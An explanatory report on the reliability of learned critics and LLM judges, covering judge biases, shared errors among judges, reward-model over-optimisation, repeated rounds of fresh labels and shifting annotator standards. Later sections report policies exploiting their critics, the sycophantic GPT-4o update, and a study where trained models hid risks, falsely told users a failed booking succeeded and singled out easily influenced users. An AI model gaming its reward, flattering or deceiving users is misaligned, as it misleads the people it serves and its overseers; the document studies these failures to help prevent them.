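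The critics also learned different things from their training sets. The high-agreement critic's scores had a rank correlation of 0.75 with experts' ratings of factual consistency in news summaries, and 0.35 with their ratings of coherence. For the critic trained on the spread, the correlations were 0.35 and 0.54. Gooding and Mansoor argue that annotators agree most when one summary is obviously worse, and that a model can learn only superficial lessons from such pairs. If so, dropping every disputed pair raises a dataset's kappa but also removes some of the finer distinctions. Each set was small, however, and these differences might not recur in another sample.

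### Asking five people and asking one critic five times

If five clerks judge a pair independently and each is right 75% of the time, the majority is right with probability

10 × 0.75³ × 0.25² + 5 × 0.75⁴ × 0.25 + 0.75⁵ = 0.90.

Asking one critic to judge the same pair five times doesn't reduce errors the way asking five human annotators can. A critic that outputs a score gives the same score each time, so if it is right on 75% of pairs, repeating the question leaves its accuracy at 75%. An LLM judge's answers can vary, but any bias it has affects all of them.

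*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) found that a judge can be consistent and still be biased. Of the 21 LLM judges tested, two, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, almost always repeated their verdicts while strongly favouring one position. When every pair is shown in both orders, an unbiased judge would choose each position half the time, but Qwen 3 8B chose one of them 69% of the time.

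### Length, position and self-preference

*Position bias* is a preference for the response in a particular place. Norman and colleagues found departures from 50% that ranged from 0.2 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B. Newer models generally did better, but GPT-5.4 was still 8.3 points off. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) calls position bias negligible in five judges, including Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was 12.5 points off in Norman and colleagues' study. The results probably differ because Soumik showed the judges two identical responses and let them declare a tie, which is easy when the texts match. A judge may rely on position only when it has to choose between different responses that seem about equally good.

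The evidence on *length bias* also depends on how researchers measure it. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between a judge's verdict and the difference in length; it was below 0.011 for all 21 judges. Soumik expanded answers to about 2.8 times their length without trying to improve them, then subtracted the share of verdicts for the short version from the share for the long one. The result was +0.44 for Llama 3.3 70B, +0.40 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and −0.12 for Claude Sonnet 4, which chose the short version slightly more often. Expanding one answer isolates length better than comparing ordinary answers, which also differ in quality, although some of the added text may have been useful.

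Mikhailov and colleagues avoid that problem by using human annotators as the baseline. If annotators prefer the longer of two answers 60% of the time, a judge that also prefers it 60% of the time has no extra bias. Ten of their twelve judges favoured longer answers more often than the annotators did.

In Soumik's tests, formatting affected the judges more than length did. When five judges compared the same content with headings and bullet points and in plain prose, four strongly preferred the formatted version, with scores from +0.40 to +0.76. On a sample of 30 pairs, those four chose the formatted version 73–97% of the time, while two human annotators chose it 57% of the time.

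*Self-preference* is a judge's tendency to favour answers from its own model or family. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, measures it by comparing the ranks that different judges give to the same answer. Counting wins would not be enough, because a good model may be right to rank its own answers first. If a model ranks its own answers 1.8 on average and other judges rank them 2.4, its self-preference is 0.6 places. The study also subtracts the effect of position. Mikhailov and colleagues compared judges with annotators and with unrelated judges, and found self-preference in nine of twelve pairings of a judge with a model from its own family, most clearly on naturalness and overall quality.

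### Shared mistakes

Using several judges cancels these biases only if the judges have different ones. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine language models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39. For n judges with correlation ρ, the number of independent judges whose average would vary as much is

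n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ),

which here is 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2. Even an unlimited number of such judges would be worth only 1/0.39, or 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, while independent judges of the same quality would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time. By a similar calculation, panels of ten people were worth four to six independent votes. This comparison favours people somewhat, since human votes also defined the correct answers.

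Better judges can share even more of their errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) measured a correlation of 0.56 between the errors of GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on RewardBench comparisons, where each was right 91–93% of the time. Together, the three were equivalent to 1.4 independent judges. Weaker open models shared few errors with frontier models, but adding them didn't always help. A majority vote of a mixed panel of eleven was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three frontier models alone. In *PRIMEAPE*, a vote among the five best judges was no more accurate than the best judge alone (68.2% versus 68.8%).

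### Estimating error rates without true labels

When several annotators label the same pairs, a program can estimate how often each one is wrong without knowing any correct answers. Dawid and Skene described the standard method in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (1979). Suppose a supervisor is right 90% of the time and two clerks 60% of the time each, their errors are independent, and either draft is equally likely to be the better one. The program doesn't know these rates and proceeds as follows:

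1. It treats the majority vote on each pair as the provisional answer.
2. It counts how often each person matches that answer. Over many pairs, this is 82% for the supervisor and 76% for each clerk.
3. It uses these rates to recalculate the probability of each answer. When the clerks outvote the supervisor, the chance that she is right is now 31%, because 0.82 × 0.24 × 0.24 is 0.047 and 0.18 × 0.76 × 0.76 is 0.104.
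4. It estimates everyone's rates again, counting each answer in proportion to its probability, and repeats the last two steps until the rates stop changing.

The estimated accuracies settle at 90% for the supervisor and 60% for each clerk. When the clerks outvote the supervisor, she now has an 80% probability of being right, so the program chooses her answer over the majority's. The full method estimates a separate error rate for each correct answer, which also reveals a clerk who tends to pick whichever draft comes first.

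This works because the rate at which independent annotators agree depends only on their accuracy. If two people are right with probabilities p and q, then twice their agreement rate minus 1 equals (2p − 1)(2q − 1). The supervisor agrees with each clerk 58% of the time, which gives 0.16, and the clerks agree with each other 52% of the time, which gives 0.04. If p is the supervisor's accuracy, (2p − 1)² is therefore 0.16 × 0.16 / 0.04 = 0.64, and p is 0.9.

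Two critics trained on similar data now replace the clerks. Each is still right 60% of the time, but they agree with each other 90% of the time because they share most of their mistakes. The same calculation gives (2p − 1)² = 0.16 × 0.16 / 0.8 = 0.032 for the supervisor. The method estimates that she is right 59% of the time and the critics 95%, because it counts their agreement as proof of accuracy. The same error can occur with a minority of annotators whose tastes differ from everyone else's.

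On Kohli's main dataset, the method was right 70.7% of the time, compared with 72.0% for a plain majority vote. It did slightly better than the vote on another dataset (89.5% compared with 88.7%) and about the same on two more. Choosing judges from different companies would not make their errors independent, because errors correlated almost as strongly between model families (0.39) as within them (0.44). The language models in *TaP* agreed with each other more than 90% of the time, well above the rate for people, but this could mean either that they were accurate or that they made the same mistakes.

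Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted labels to measure each judge's accuracy and how much the judges' errors overlap. They also used 100 such labels per dataset to choose between a majority vote and rules that allow for shared errors. The majority vote was the best choice on all eight factuality datasets they tried. At the complaints desk, the random audit could supply some of the trusted labels.

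## Why a critic becomes less reliable as the policy changes

A random audit measures how accurate a critic is on the policy's current drafts. Training on the critic's scores changes what the policy writes, and the same critic may judge the new drafts much less accurately.

In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), Ibarz, Leike and colleagues froze fully trained critics and used them to train new policies from scratch. In some games, the predicted reward kept rising while the game score fell. Leike and colleagues reprinted the result in their 2018 paper on reward modelling as an example of a policy exploiting its critic.

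The failure of the critics in the 2017 *Pong* ablation was less surprising, because they were trained only on clips from the start of the policy's training. The frozen critics were trained on comparisons collected over a whole earlier run. Presumably those comparisons had corrected the critics' mistakes in the situations the first policy reached, but the new policies reached different situations.

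### Lucky errors and unfamiliar letters

Part of the problem is selection. Suppose the policy writes 100 drafts of equal quality, and the critic's scores contain random errors with a standard deviation of 1. The top-scoring draft will score about 2.5 points too high, because it has the largest positive error. Training has much the same effect as picking the top draft, because it makes high-scoring outputs more common.

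If the drafts also differ in quality, some of the gain is real. Gao and colleagues give the formula for the case where the true values X and the errors Z are independent and normally distributed. A draft with score s has an expected true value of

E[X] + (s − E[X] − E[Z]) × Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z)).

If quality and the critic's error vary equally, a draft that scores 2 points above average is on average only 1 point better than average. The score overstates the improvement, but higher-scoring drafts are still better on average. Selecting for errors of this kind therefore can't explain why the Atari scores fell.

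For true quality to fall as training continues, the critic has to overrate outputs unlike those it learned from. Suppose staff have compared letters of 50 to 150 words, and in that range each extra 50 words adds a point of quality, from 1 point at 50 words to 3 at 150. Beyond 150 words, each extra 50 takes a point away. A critic that has learned "longer is better" gives a 300-word letter 6 points, while its true value is 0. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline in their experiments to failures of this kind, and report seeing policies write very long answers where people would have preferred short ones.

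Collecting more comparisons of the starting policy's drafts may not help. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) point out in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that with unlimited comparisons of those drafts, a critic becomes the best approximation its network can manage on them. If the network is too limited to match people's preferences everywhere, a different approximation would be best for the drafts the policy writes later. A critic that can only fit a straight line relating length to quality already fits the short letters perfectly, so a million more short letters would not change the line.

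The two causes make each other worse, because a critic's largest errors are likely to be on unfamiliar letters, and training favours the letters that the critic overrates by a wide margin.

### The rise and fall of true quality

Gao and colleagues measured how far a policy can go before this happens. Taking their simulated annotator's scores as the true reward, they found that it depends on d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. When a program picks the draft the critic scores highest out of n, the true reward is

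R = d(α − βd).

Here R is the gain over the starting policy, α sets how fast quality improves at first, and β sets how quickly the critic's errors cancel that improvement. With α = 1 and β = 0.25, R is d − 0.25d². It peaks where its slope, 1 − 0.5d, is zero, at d = 2 and a KL divergence of 4 nats. Solving ln n − (n − 1)/n = 4 for the number of drafts, n, gives about 147.

| Drafts per complaint | KL divergence (nats) | d | True reward |
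|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 16.00 | 4.00 | 0.00 |

With these numbers, a desk that stopped at 16 drafts would get 90% of the maximum gain with about a ninth of the computing needed to reach that maximum. Going past the peak reduces the gain only slightly at first, since a thousand drafts still give 95% of the maximum.

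Gao and colleagues chose the formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 drafts, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

For reinforcement learning, the curve is

R = d(α − β log d).

The second formula peaks at log d = α/β − 1. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, the peak is at d = 2.7, a KL divergence of 7.4 nats, and the gain returns to zero at d = 7.4, or 55 nats. The values of β are not comparable between the two formulas, and the second formula fails very close to the starting policy, where it implies an infinitely steep rise.

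Reinforcement learning produces a much larger KL divergence than picking the best draft does, both when it improves the outputs and when it makes them worse. The same number of nats therefore doesn't indicate the same amount of improvement or damage for the two methods. Gao and colleagues point out that a policy can also change in ways unrelated to quality, which increases the divergence without affecting either score.

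Larger critics had a smaller β, so their policies could train further before quality fell. In reinforcement learning, α hardly depended on the critic's size. More labels also helped, but critics of every size did little better than chance until they had about 2,000 comparisons. Using four times as many labels brought a substantial improvement that training four times on the same labels did not. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from training than one with 1.2 billion because it started out better, but both peaked at almost the same divergence.

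The complaints desk cannot see this curve, because the critic's score keeps rising past the peak. To find the peak, staff would have to judge samples of letters from several points in training.

### Whether the curves hold elsewhere

Doing without a critic doesn't avoid the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examines DPO and related methods, which train the policy directly on comparisons. It uses GPT-4's verdicts in place of the true reward. The reinforcement-learning formula also fitted these methods, with half the typical error of a quadratic curve. Correcting for length changed the results but didn't stop over-optimisation, and may have made it worse.

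The original experiments left one practical question open, because Gao and colleagues found no neat rule for how α and β depend on the number of labels. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive one from a simplified model. In the model, the gain over the starting policy can't exceed

σ√(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where σ is the spread of true quality, K the KL divergence the policy may use, M the number of comparisons, and p the chance that any given response is a possible answer to the new prompt.

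M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, and on average 2pM of those would suit the complaint at hand. At best, the labels identify the best of those 2pM responses, and the best of many random draws improves only slowly as the number of draws grows. With 10,000 comparisons and p = 0.01, the ceiling is 3.3σ, and the labels stop being useful after the policy has diverged by about 5.3 nats. With 100,000 comparisons, the ceiling is only about 20% higher, at 3.9σ, and the useful divergence is 7.6 nats.

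Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with critics of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and a 70-billion-parameter simulated annotator. As the number of comparisons, M, rose from 600 to 300,000, the best true reward closely followed the square root of log M (R² between 0.95 and 0.99). Growth in proportion to M or to its square root fitted far worse. For the smallest critic, log M fitted about as well as its square root, so the exact form is uncertain.

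The experiment added comparisons by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons on each, so it mainly shows the value of covering more kinds of question. It also selected from or reweighted a fixed pool of responses instead of training policies. The broad conclusion is still useful to a team with a fixed budget. More labels justify more training, but the amount of training they justify grows slowly.

### Four rounds of fresh labels

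The obvious remedy is to have people compare the new policy's outputs and fit a new critic. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) examines the effects of repeating this several times.

The experiments used a policy with 410 million parameters and critics with 70 million, or 160 million in a second set of runs. A reward model with 7 billion parameters simulated the annotator. In each of four rounds, the latest policy generated pairs of responses to 1,000 instructions, the reward model chose between them, a new critic was trained on the choices, and a policy was trained using that critic for 6,000 steps. Nearly every version was run eight times with different random seeds.

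The critic could learn from only the latest round of labels, from an equal sample of every round, or from all the labels so far. Using all the labels worked best, most clearly at divergences between 50 and 200 nats. Equal sampling came second and was only slightly better than using the latest round.

In the version that used only the latest labels, the fourth critic learned from no more comparisons than the first. Beyond about 200 nats, first-round policies collapsed to negative true rewards, while fourth-round policies stayed above zero, whichever labels their critics had used. Fresh labels therefore helped even when their number stayed the same. By the fourth round, the pooled critic had four times as much data as the others, so its lead doesn't show that old labels are as useful as new ones. It also took about four times as long to train.

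Each round could start from the initial policy, the previous round's final policy, or a point between the previous round's starting and final parameters. Restarting from the initial policy was the safest. When training continued from the previous round's final policy, over-optimisation in the early rounds was hard to undo, and the average true reward never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds. Wolf and colleagues attribute this partly to a loss of variety. After long training, a policy produces much the same output every time, so even a better critic has few different outputs to compare.

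Starting from an in-between point gave steady improvement on average but didn't fix the runs that had gone most badly wrong. It worked better with the larger critics, and Wolf and colleagues think it might match restarting over more rounds. Restarting, however, discards the previous policy's training and keeps only the labels.

The gap between the critic's scores and the true reward narrowed with each round, but only slightly after the third, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth under every version. Wolf and colleagues also compared the full distribution of the critic's scores with the annotator's, because an average can miss errors on the highest-scoring outputs. In each round, the mismatch was small while the policy's outputs resembled those the critic had learned from and grew once they no longer did. It grew fastest in the first round.

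The experiment probably exaggerates the benefit of refreshing the critic. Its KL penalty was only 0.0001, so the policies could move much further than most engineers would allow, and each critic in the first round had just 1,000 comparisons. The simulated annotator also applied the same standard in every round, which human annotators may not do.

### How often developers refresh the critic

Developers adopted repeated rounds before anyone had studied them this closely. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic updated their critics and policies about once a week with new human comparisons. According to Wolf and colleagues, the team did this because its critics had few examples of high-scoring responses and were unreliable on them, and it restarted from the initial policy each time. Meta's researchers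 also collected comparisons in weekly batches for Llama 2 (2023), using recent versions of the model to write the responses. Ackermann and colleagues describe the training of Llama 3 (2024) as several rounds of sampling from the model, labelling pairs and running DPO.

Updating the critic weekly is convenient for managing annotators, but developers' choice of that interval doesn't show that it is the best one. Asghari and colleagues (2026) updated their critic far more often, after every 64 comparisons, though with simulated labels.

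Gao and colleagues offer a way to estimate what more frequent refreshing is worth. Suppose a policy travels a total distance d in k equal stages, with a new critic for each stage. If α and β stay the same and the distances add up, the true reward rises by

β × d × log k.

In the earlier example, with α = 1, β = 0.5 and d = 7.4, a single critic leaves no gain. Two stages give a gain of 2.6, four give 5.1 and eight give 7.7. Each doubling adds about 2.6 but also doubles the number of times the desk has to collect labels. The estimate must fail with enough stages, because the formula behind it does not hold over very short distances.

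This calculation assumes that each stage continues from the last policy, which was the worst choice in Wolf and colleagues' experiment. The two results are compatible because each stage in the calculation ends before much damage is done, while Wolf and colleagues trained for 6,000 steps every round and often went well past the peak. A desk that wants to keep its trained policy between rounds should therefore stop each round early.

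### KL penalties and ensembles

A KL penalty needs no new labels, but in Gao and colleagues' experiments it worked no better than stopping training sooner. At any given KL divergence, policies trained with and without the penalty had the same true reward, but the critic scored the penalised ones higher, so it overestimated their reward more. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend heavily on their training settings.

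The penalty also applies to good and bad changes alike. If the best possible letter is very unlike anything the starting policy writes, a strong penalty prevents the policy from producing it, just as it prevents gibberish.

An ensemble tries to restrain the policy only where the critics are unsure. Suppose three critics score two letters:

| Letter | Critic 1 | Critic 2 | Critic 3 | Mean | Lowest |
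|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apology | 1.2 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Voucher | 3.0 | 2.0 | −1.0 | 1.3 | −1.0 |

Training on the critics' mean score favours the voucher, but one critic gives it a low score, so training on the lowest score favours the apology. This second approach, *worst-case optimisation*, is more cautious, but it may also reject a good letter that one critic scores too low.

Wolf and colleagues tried both averaging the critics' scores and worst-case optimisation, using the critics from all rounds so far as the ensemble. With 70-million-parameter critics, averaging the scores was no better than using the latest critic alone. By the fourth round, both methods came close to the results of pooling the labels when the critics had 160 million parameters. They also averaged the critics' parameters to make a single network, which performed about as well as the ensemble and took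 less compute to run.

Taking the lowest score does not catch mistakes that all three critics share. If they all learned from letters of 50 to 150 words, they may each give the 300-word letter 6 points, so the lowest score is also 6. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) state their conclusion in the title of *Helping or Herding? Reward Model Ensembles Mitigate but do not Eliminate Reward Hacking*.

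### Reweighting the old labels

Ackermann and colleagues try to correct the critic without collecting anything new. Their method, *off-policy corrected reward modelling*, refits the critic to the old comparisons but gives more weight to the pairs that the current policy would be likely to write. The weight of a pair is

[π_new(A) × π_new(B)] / [π_old(A) × π_old(B)],

where π_old(A) and π_new(A) are the probabilities that the starting policy and the current policy give to draft A. This technique, *importance weighting*, makes the average loss on old pairs equal, in expectation, to the loss on pairs from the new policy.

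Suppose the starting policy wrote apologies 60% of the time, explanations 39% and vouchers 1%, and the current policy writes them 20%, 60% and 20% of the time. Of 1,000 old comparisons, about half are between letters of the same type. The rest look like this:

| Pair | Old comparisons | Weight of each | Total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apology and explanation | 468 | 0.51 | 240 |
| Apology and voucher | 12 | 6.7 | 80 |
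| Explanation and voucher | 8 | 31 | 240 |

The eight comparisons of explanations with vouchers now count for as much as the 468 of apologies with explanations. This balance is right for the current policy, but a couple of labeling errors among the eight would badly mislead the critic. Ackermann and colleagues prove an upper bound on the critic's error that is proportional to the largest weight. The part of the bound due to chance shrinks with the square root of the number of labels, so offsetting a largest weight of 31 would take about 950 times as many labels.

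The weights for real letters are far more extreme, because a letter's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If two drafts have 200 tokens between them and the new policy makes each token twice as likely, the weight is 2²⁰⁰, a number with 61 digits. Ackermann and colleagues therefore raise the weights to the power 0.001, which turns 2²⁰⁰ into 1.15. In their main language experiments they also include some of the new policy's probability in the denominator, which caps the ratio at 10 before it is raised to that power. Pairs the new policy would rarely write still lose some weight, but no pair gains more than about 0.2%.

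Even so, the complete method worked well. On the Reddit summaries, a 1-billion-parameter policy beat the reference summaries 73.6% of the time, compared with 62.9% for ordinary training on one critic. An 8-billion-parameter simulated annotator judged the results, and both figures are averages over three runs. The method took 653 minutes, only 104 more than ordinary training, because refitting a critic takes much less time than training a policy. It also did better when GPT-4.1 Nano supplied the labels and judged the results, winning 70.4% of the time compared with 57.0%.

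Most of this improvement may not come from reweighting. Each time Ackermann and colleagues refitted the critic, they also moved the reference point of the KL penalty to the current policy, so the policy could travel further. They tested the parts separately, with one run each:

| Version | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 59.6% |
| Ordinary training, resetting the value function | 60.0% |
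| Ordinary training, moving the KL reference | 67.5% |
| Full method, two stages | 68.6% |
| Full method, three stages | 71.7% |

Moving the reference accounts for 7.9 of the 12.1 points between ordinary training and the best version. The remaining 4.2 points are modest evidence for reweighting, because runs of the same method differ by a few points. Weakening the KL penalty in ordinary training also helped, but less than the full method. *ProRL* (2025), a project on longer reinforcement learning, independently adopted a moving reference, without the reweighting.

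Later stages brought smaller gains, as in Wolf and colleagues' experiment. The win rate was 74.4% after four stages and 74.9% after five, again in a single run.

### Letters that nobody has compared

Suppose the starting policy offered to phone the customer in one letter out of 100,000. The 1,000 old comparisons contain 2,000 letters, so there is about a 2% chance that any of them offers a call. After training, the policy offers a call in 30% of its letters, perhaps because the critic gives the friendly tone higher scores.

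Refitting the critic means minimising a weighted sum of losses,

w₁ℓ₁ + w₂ℓ₂ + … + w₁₀₀₀ℓ₁₀₀₀,

with one term for each old comparison. None of these terms involves a letter that offers a call. Changing the weights makes some existing judgements count for more and others for less, but no choice of weights adds a judgement about phone calls.

This is consistent with the proof that importance weighting works with unlimited data. The proof requires the starting policy to give some probability to everything the new policy might write, and language models do, because they never give any text a probability of exactly zero. With enough millions of comparisons, some would include a call, but the desk has only 1,000.

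This limit is clearest in Aouad and colleagues' simplified model, where the quality of each response is independent of the others. The best estimate for a response in no labelled pair is then the overall average, however the other responses were labelled. A real critic can do better by using the similarities between a letter offering a call and other letters. It may have learned that staff like personal attention and correctly predict that they would like a call. Or it may rate the letter too highly because it never learned that the company has nobody to make the calls. Reweighting can change which of the old letters influence the prediction, but the prediction still depends on letters that didn't offer a call.

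Having the new policy write more letters doesn't help either unless someone judges them. Ackermann and colleagues tested an earlier method, Reward Learning on Policy. It has the current policy write several replies to each prompt, groups them by meaning, and labels a reply from the largest group as the better one. The label therefore reflects what the policy writes most often, so if a policy had started offering calls, the labels could reinforce that habit. On the Reddit summaries, the method won 57.1% of comparisons, which was no improvement on ordinary training, and results varied widely between runs.

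A KL penalty would make the policy offer phone calls less often, whether or not customers want them. The critics in an ensemble might score letters that offer calls differently, which would at least show the desk which letters to check. If a clerk who knows that nobody is free to ring then compares a letter offering a call with a plain apology, that one label provides more information about phone calls than the previous thousand labels.

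## When annotators, guidelines and standards change

A critic can become less accurate even if the policy's letters stay the same, because the people whose choices it predicts may start to choose differently. This can happen in four ways:

| What changes | Example at the complaints desk | What the old labels are now worth |
|---|---|---|
| The annotators | Two clerks leave, and their replacements prefer shorter letters | They partly record the tastes of people who have left |
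| The guidelines | Staff must now reject any letter that promises a refund before the depot confirms the loss | Labels on letters that promise refunds are out of date, but most others still hold |
| An annotator's own standards | After reading hundreds of apologies, a clerk starts to find them insincere | Her early labels conflict with her recent ones |
| The policy's influence on annotators | Staff read the policy's letters all day and come to see its style as normal | They show what staff wanted before the policy affected them |

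Clerks who disagree with each other on the same day are a separate matter, since that disagreement may stay constant for years.

### New annotators and new guidelines

*CALICO* (Yuan, Gu and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a change of annotator can matter. It describes a system that turns a *codebook*, a written guide to the labels and the rules for choosing them, into prompts for a language model. Two trained coders used the same codebook to label messages that people had sent to AI companions. They agreed on a message's level of intimacy only 34.8% of the time.

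The researchers then tuned one prompt on each coder's labels. The prompt for coder A matched A's labels on 75.2% of new messages but B's on only 41.0%. The prompt for coder B matched B's on 71.4% and A's on 51.4%. If B replaced A, the measured accuracy of A's prompt would fall from 75% to 41%, even with the same messages, codebook and model. The test used only 35 messages, so the percentages are rough, but the gaps are large. Changing annotators can evidently change the standard even when the guidelines stay the same.

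A change of guidelines is easier to handle because it is deliberate and has a date. CALICO stores experts' written feedback under the codebook version it refers to. The system condenses the feedback into rules, proposes a new prompt and shows the expert which words would change. It saves the new version only if the expert approves. This leaves a record of the instructions the model had when it produced each label. Yuan, Gu and colleagues did not test the system with users, so it is unclear how carefully people would read the proposed changes.

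When experts have already labelled some examples, CALICO can also tune the prompt automatically and return to an earlier version if accuracy drops too far. If the guidelines have changed since the experts labelled those examples, a prompt that correctly follows the new rule will look less accurate than the old one, and CALICO could wrongly restore the old prompt.

The complaints desk has the same problem with its critic, but it doesn't need to discard all its old labels. After the refund rule changes, a program could find the old pairs in which either draft promises a refund. If these make up 8% of the desk's 10,000 pairs, staff can compare them again for $800, at $1 each, and keep the other 9,200 labels.

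### Standards that form during grading

A person's own standards can change with no official date to mark it, and the person may not notice. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) watched nine practitioners who had built products on language models judge a model's output. The model had picked out up to three well-known people or things from each of 100 tweets and written a sentence about each person or thing.

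Participants used a tool called EvalGen to build automatic checks of these outputs. They chose criteria, many of which GPT-4 had suggested, and marked a sample of outputs as good or bad. EvalGen wrote several checks for each criterion and kept the one that best matched participants' marks. Participants had up to 40 minutes and explained their thinking aloud.

The nine participants needed criteria to mark the outputs, but had to mark outputs to find out what their criteria were. Shankar and colleagues call the resulting changes *criteria drift*. Five participants wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, and also reinterpreted existing ones. Two of them had required every extracted item to be a proper noun, then decided it was enough for most of them to be. Another had to rethink the rule on hashtags after seeing that the model sometimes turned "#Nike" into "Nike" and sometimes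 kept the symbol. "I think it's hard to know until you see it," this participant said.

This is strong evidence against trying to write complete instructions in advance, because people can't write rules for kinds of output they haven't imagined. It is weaker evidence that preferences are unstable, because the participant who was unsure about hashtags may have had a preference all along and never needed to put it into words. Comparisons suit such a person well, because comparing outputs doesn't require stating criteria.

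Relaxing the rule on proper nouns changed some marks from bad to good, because a mark depends on how strict the annotator is. It would not change a comparison between an output with three proper nouns out of three and one with two out of three, since the first is better under either version of the rule. A new criterion, however, can reverse a preference. A clerk who realises that a letter should never blame the driver may now prefer the draft she rejected last week.

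An annotator's labels can stay consistent even when their standard has changed. One participant twice mentioned giving a bad mark only to be consistent with earlier marks.

Shankar and colleagues doubt that more time would have settled the criteria, because participants were adapting them to the outputs they saw. They compare this to courts, which keep refining their standards as new cases arrive. But the sessions were short, the nine volunteers were all experienced developers, and nobody compared the same two outputs before and after their criteria changed. We still don't know whether people's choices between two given outputs change as often as their stated criteria.

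### Ratings from people the policy can influence

A developer can also change the standard by changing whose judgements count. An OpenAI update in April 2025 made GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, noticeably *sycophantic*. The model flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after completing its release.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

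Suppose the main signal gives an honest reply 0.7 and a flattering one 0.5, while users' ratings give them 0.6 and 0.9. With 20% of the weight on users' ratings, the honest reply scores higher overall, 0.68 to 0.58. If that weight rises to 50% and the individual scores stay the same, the flattering reply scores higher, 0.70 to 0.65.

OpenAI's usual tests missed the problem. Its automatic evaluations looked good, and so did a trial with a small group of users. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update anyway. OpenAI first said, in a statement quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It has since promised to block launches over behaviour problems even when user trials look good.

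OpenAI calls its diagnosis an early assessment and gives no figures that separate the effect of the thumbs ratings from that of the other changes, so the ratings are a plausible but unproven cause. The episode also doesn't show that the update changed what users wanted.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues studied policies that could change how their raters later judged them. They trained a small language model for several rounds on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, with other language models playing the users. In one setting, users asked whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. Users who went ahead had a good experience and rated the rest of the conversation more highly. The policy learned to leave out the drawbacks, which made more users go ahead.

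In another setting, the model learned to tell users that a failed booking had succeeded, a simple case of misleading an evaluator. When GPT-4o-mini removed harmful conversations from the training data, the lying stopped, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead.

The policy could also single out the users who were easiest to influence. In simulated therapy conversations, only 2% of users rewarded the policy for encouraging harmful wishes. It learned to encourage such wishes in those users and behaved properly with the rest. This would not be visible in ratings averaged over all users, and standard tests for sycophancy often showed no change.

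The researchers wrote the instructions that determined what the simulated users rewarded, and they call the advice setting unrealistic. The study therefore shows what training can do with such ratings but doesn't measure how many real customers would give them. Williams and colleagues expect paid annotators to be harder to exploit, because the policy usually has no information about the person who will judge it. But Yuan, Gu and colleagues cite evidence that people who see a language model's suggested labels shift their own labels towards those suggestions, at least on subjective tasks.

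### Critics that learn from their own labels

If a critic trains on its own labels, its target can move even though no person has changed. The best-known version is *self-rewarding* training, introduced by Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*. One language model is both the policy and the critic:

1. The model learns from 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of how to score an answer. The researchers kept only scoring examples that agreed with human rankings.
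2. For each new prompt, the model writes four answers.
3. The same model scores each answer out of five, three times, and a program averages the scores.
4. The program pairs the highest-scoring answer with the lowest and discards the pair if they tie.
5. The model trains on these pairs with DPO, and the new version repeats the process from step 2.

This worked with a 70-billion-parameter model for as long as the researchers ran it. The model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo, as judged by GPT-4, rose from 9.9% to 15.4% to 20.4% over three versions. Its mathematics and logical reasoning did not improve.

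A simpler version shows the danger most clearly. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) defines an answer's reward as the logarithm of the probability that the model already gives it. Suppose a policy answers a complaint by defending the driver 60% of the time and apologising 40% of the time, and staff would prefer the apology. If each round maximises this reward minus a KL penalty with a weight of 1, measured from the previous round's policy, the new probabilities are proportional to the squares of the old ones. The share of replies that defend the driver rises from 60% to 69%, 84% and 96% over three rounds. If the policy had started with 60% apologies, the same process would have improved it, because the process reinforces the more probable reply and has no information about which one staff prefer.

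Voting has a similar weakness. Many systems sample several answers to a question and reward those that match the majority. Suppose six of ten answers give a refund of £20, three give the correct £14.50 and one gives £5. The vote rewards the six £20 answers and gives the three correct ones nothing, so nine of the ten rewards are mistaken. Tan, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop*, point out that these errors grow as the policy becomes more confident in a wrong answer. They also found, in controlled tests on arithmetic, that rewarding wrong answers did more harm than failing to reward right ones.

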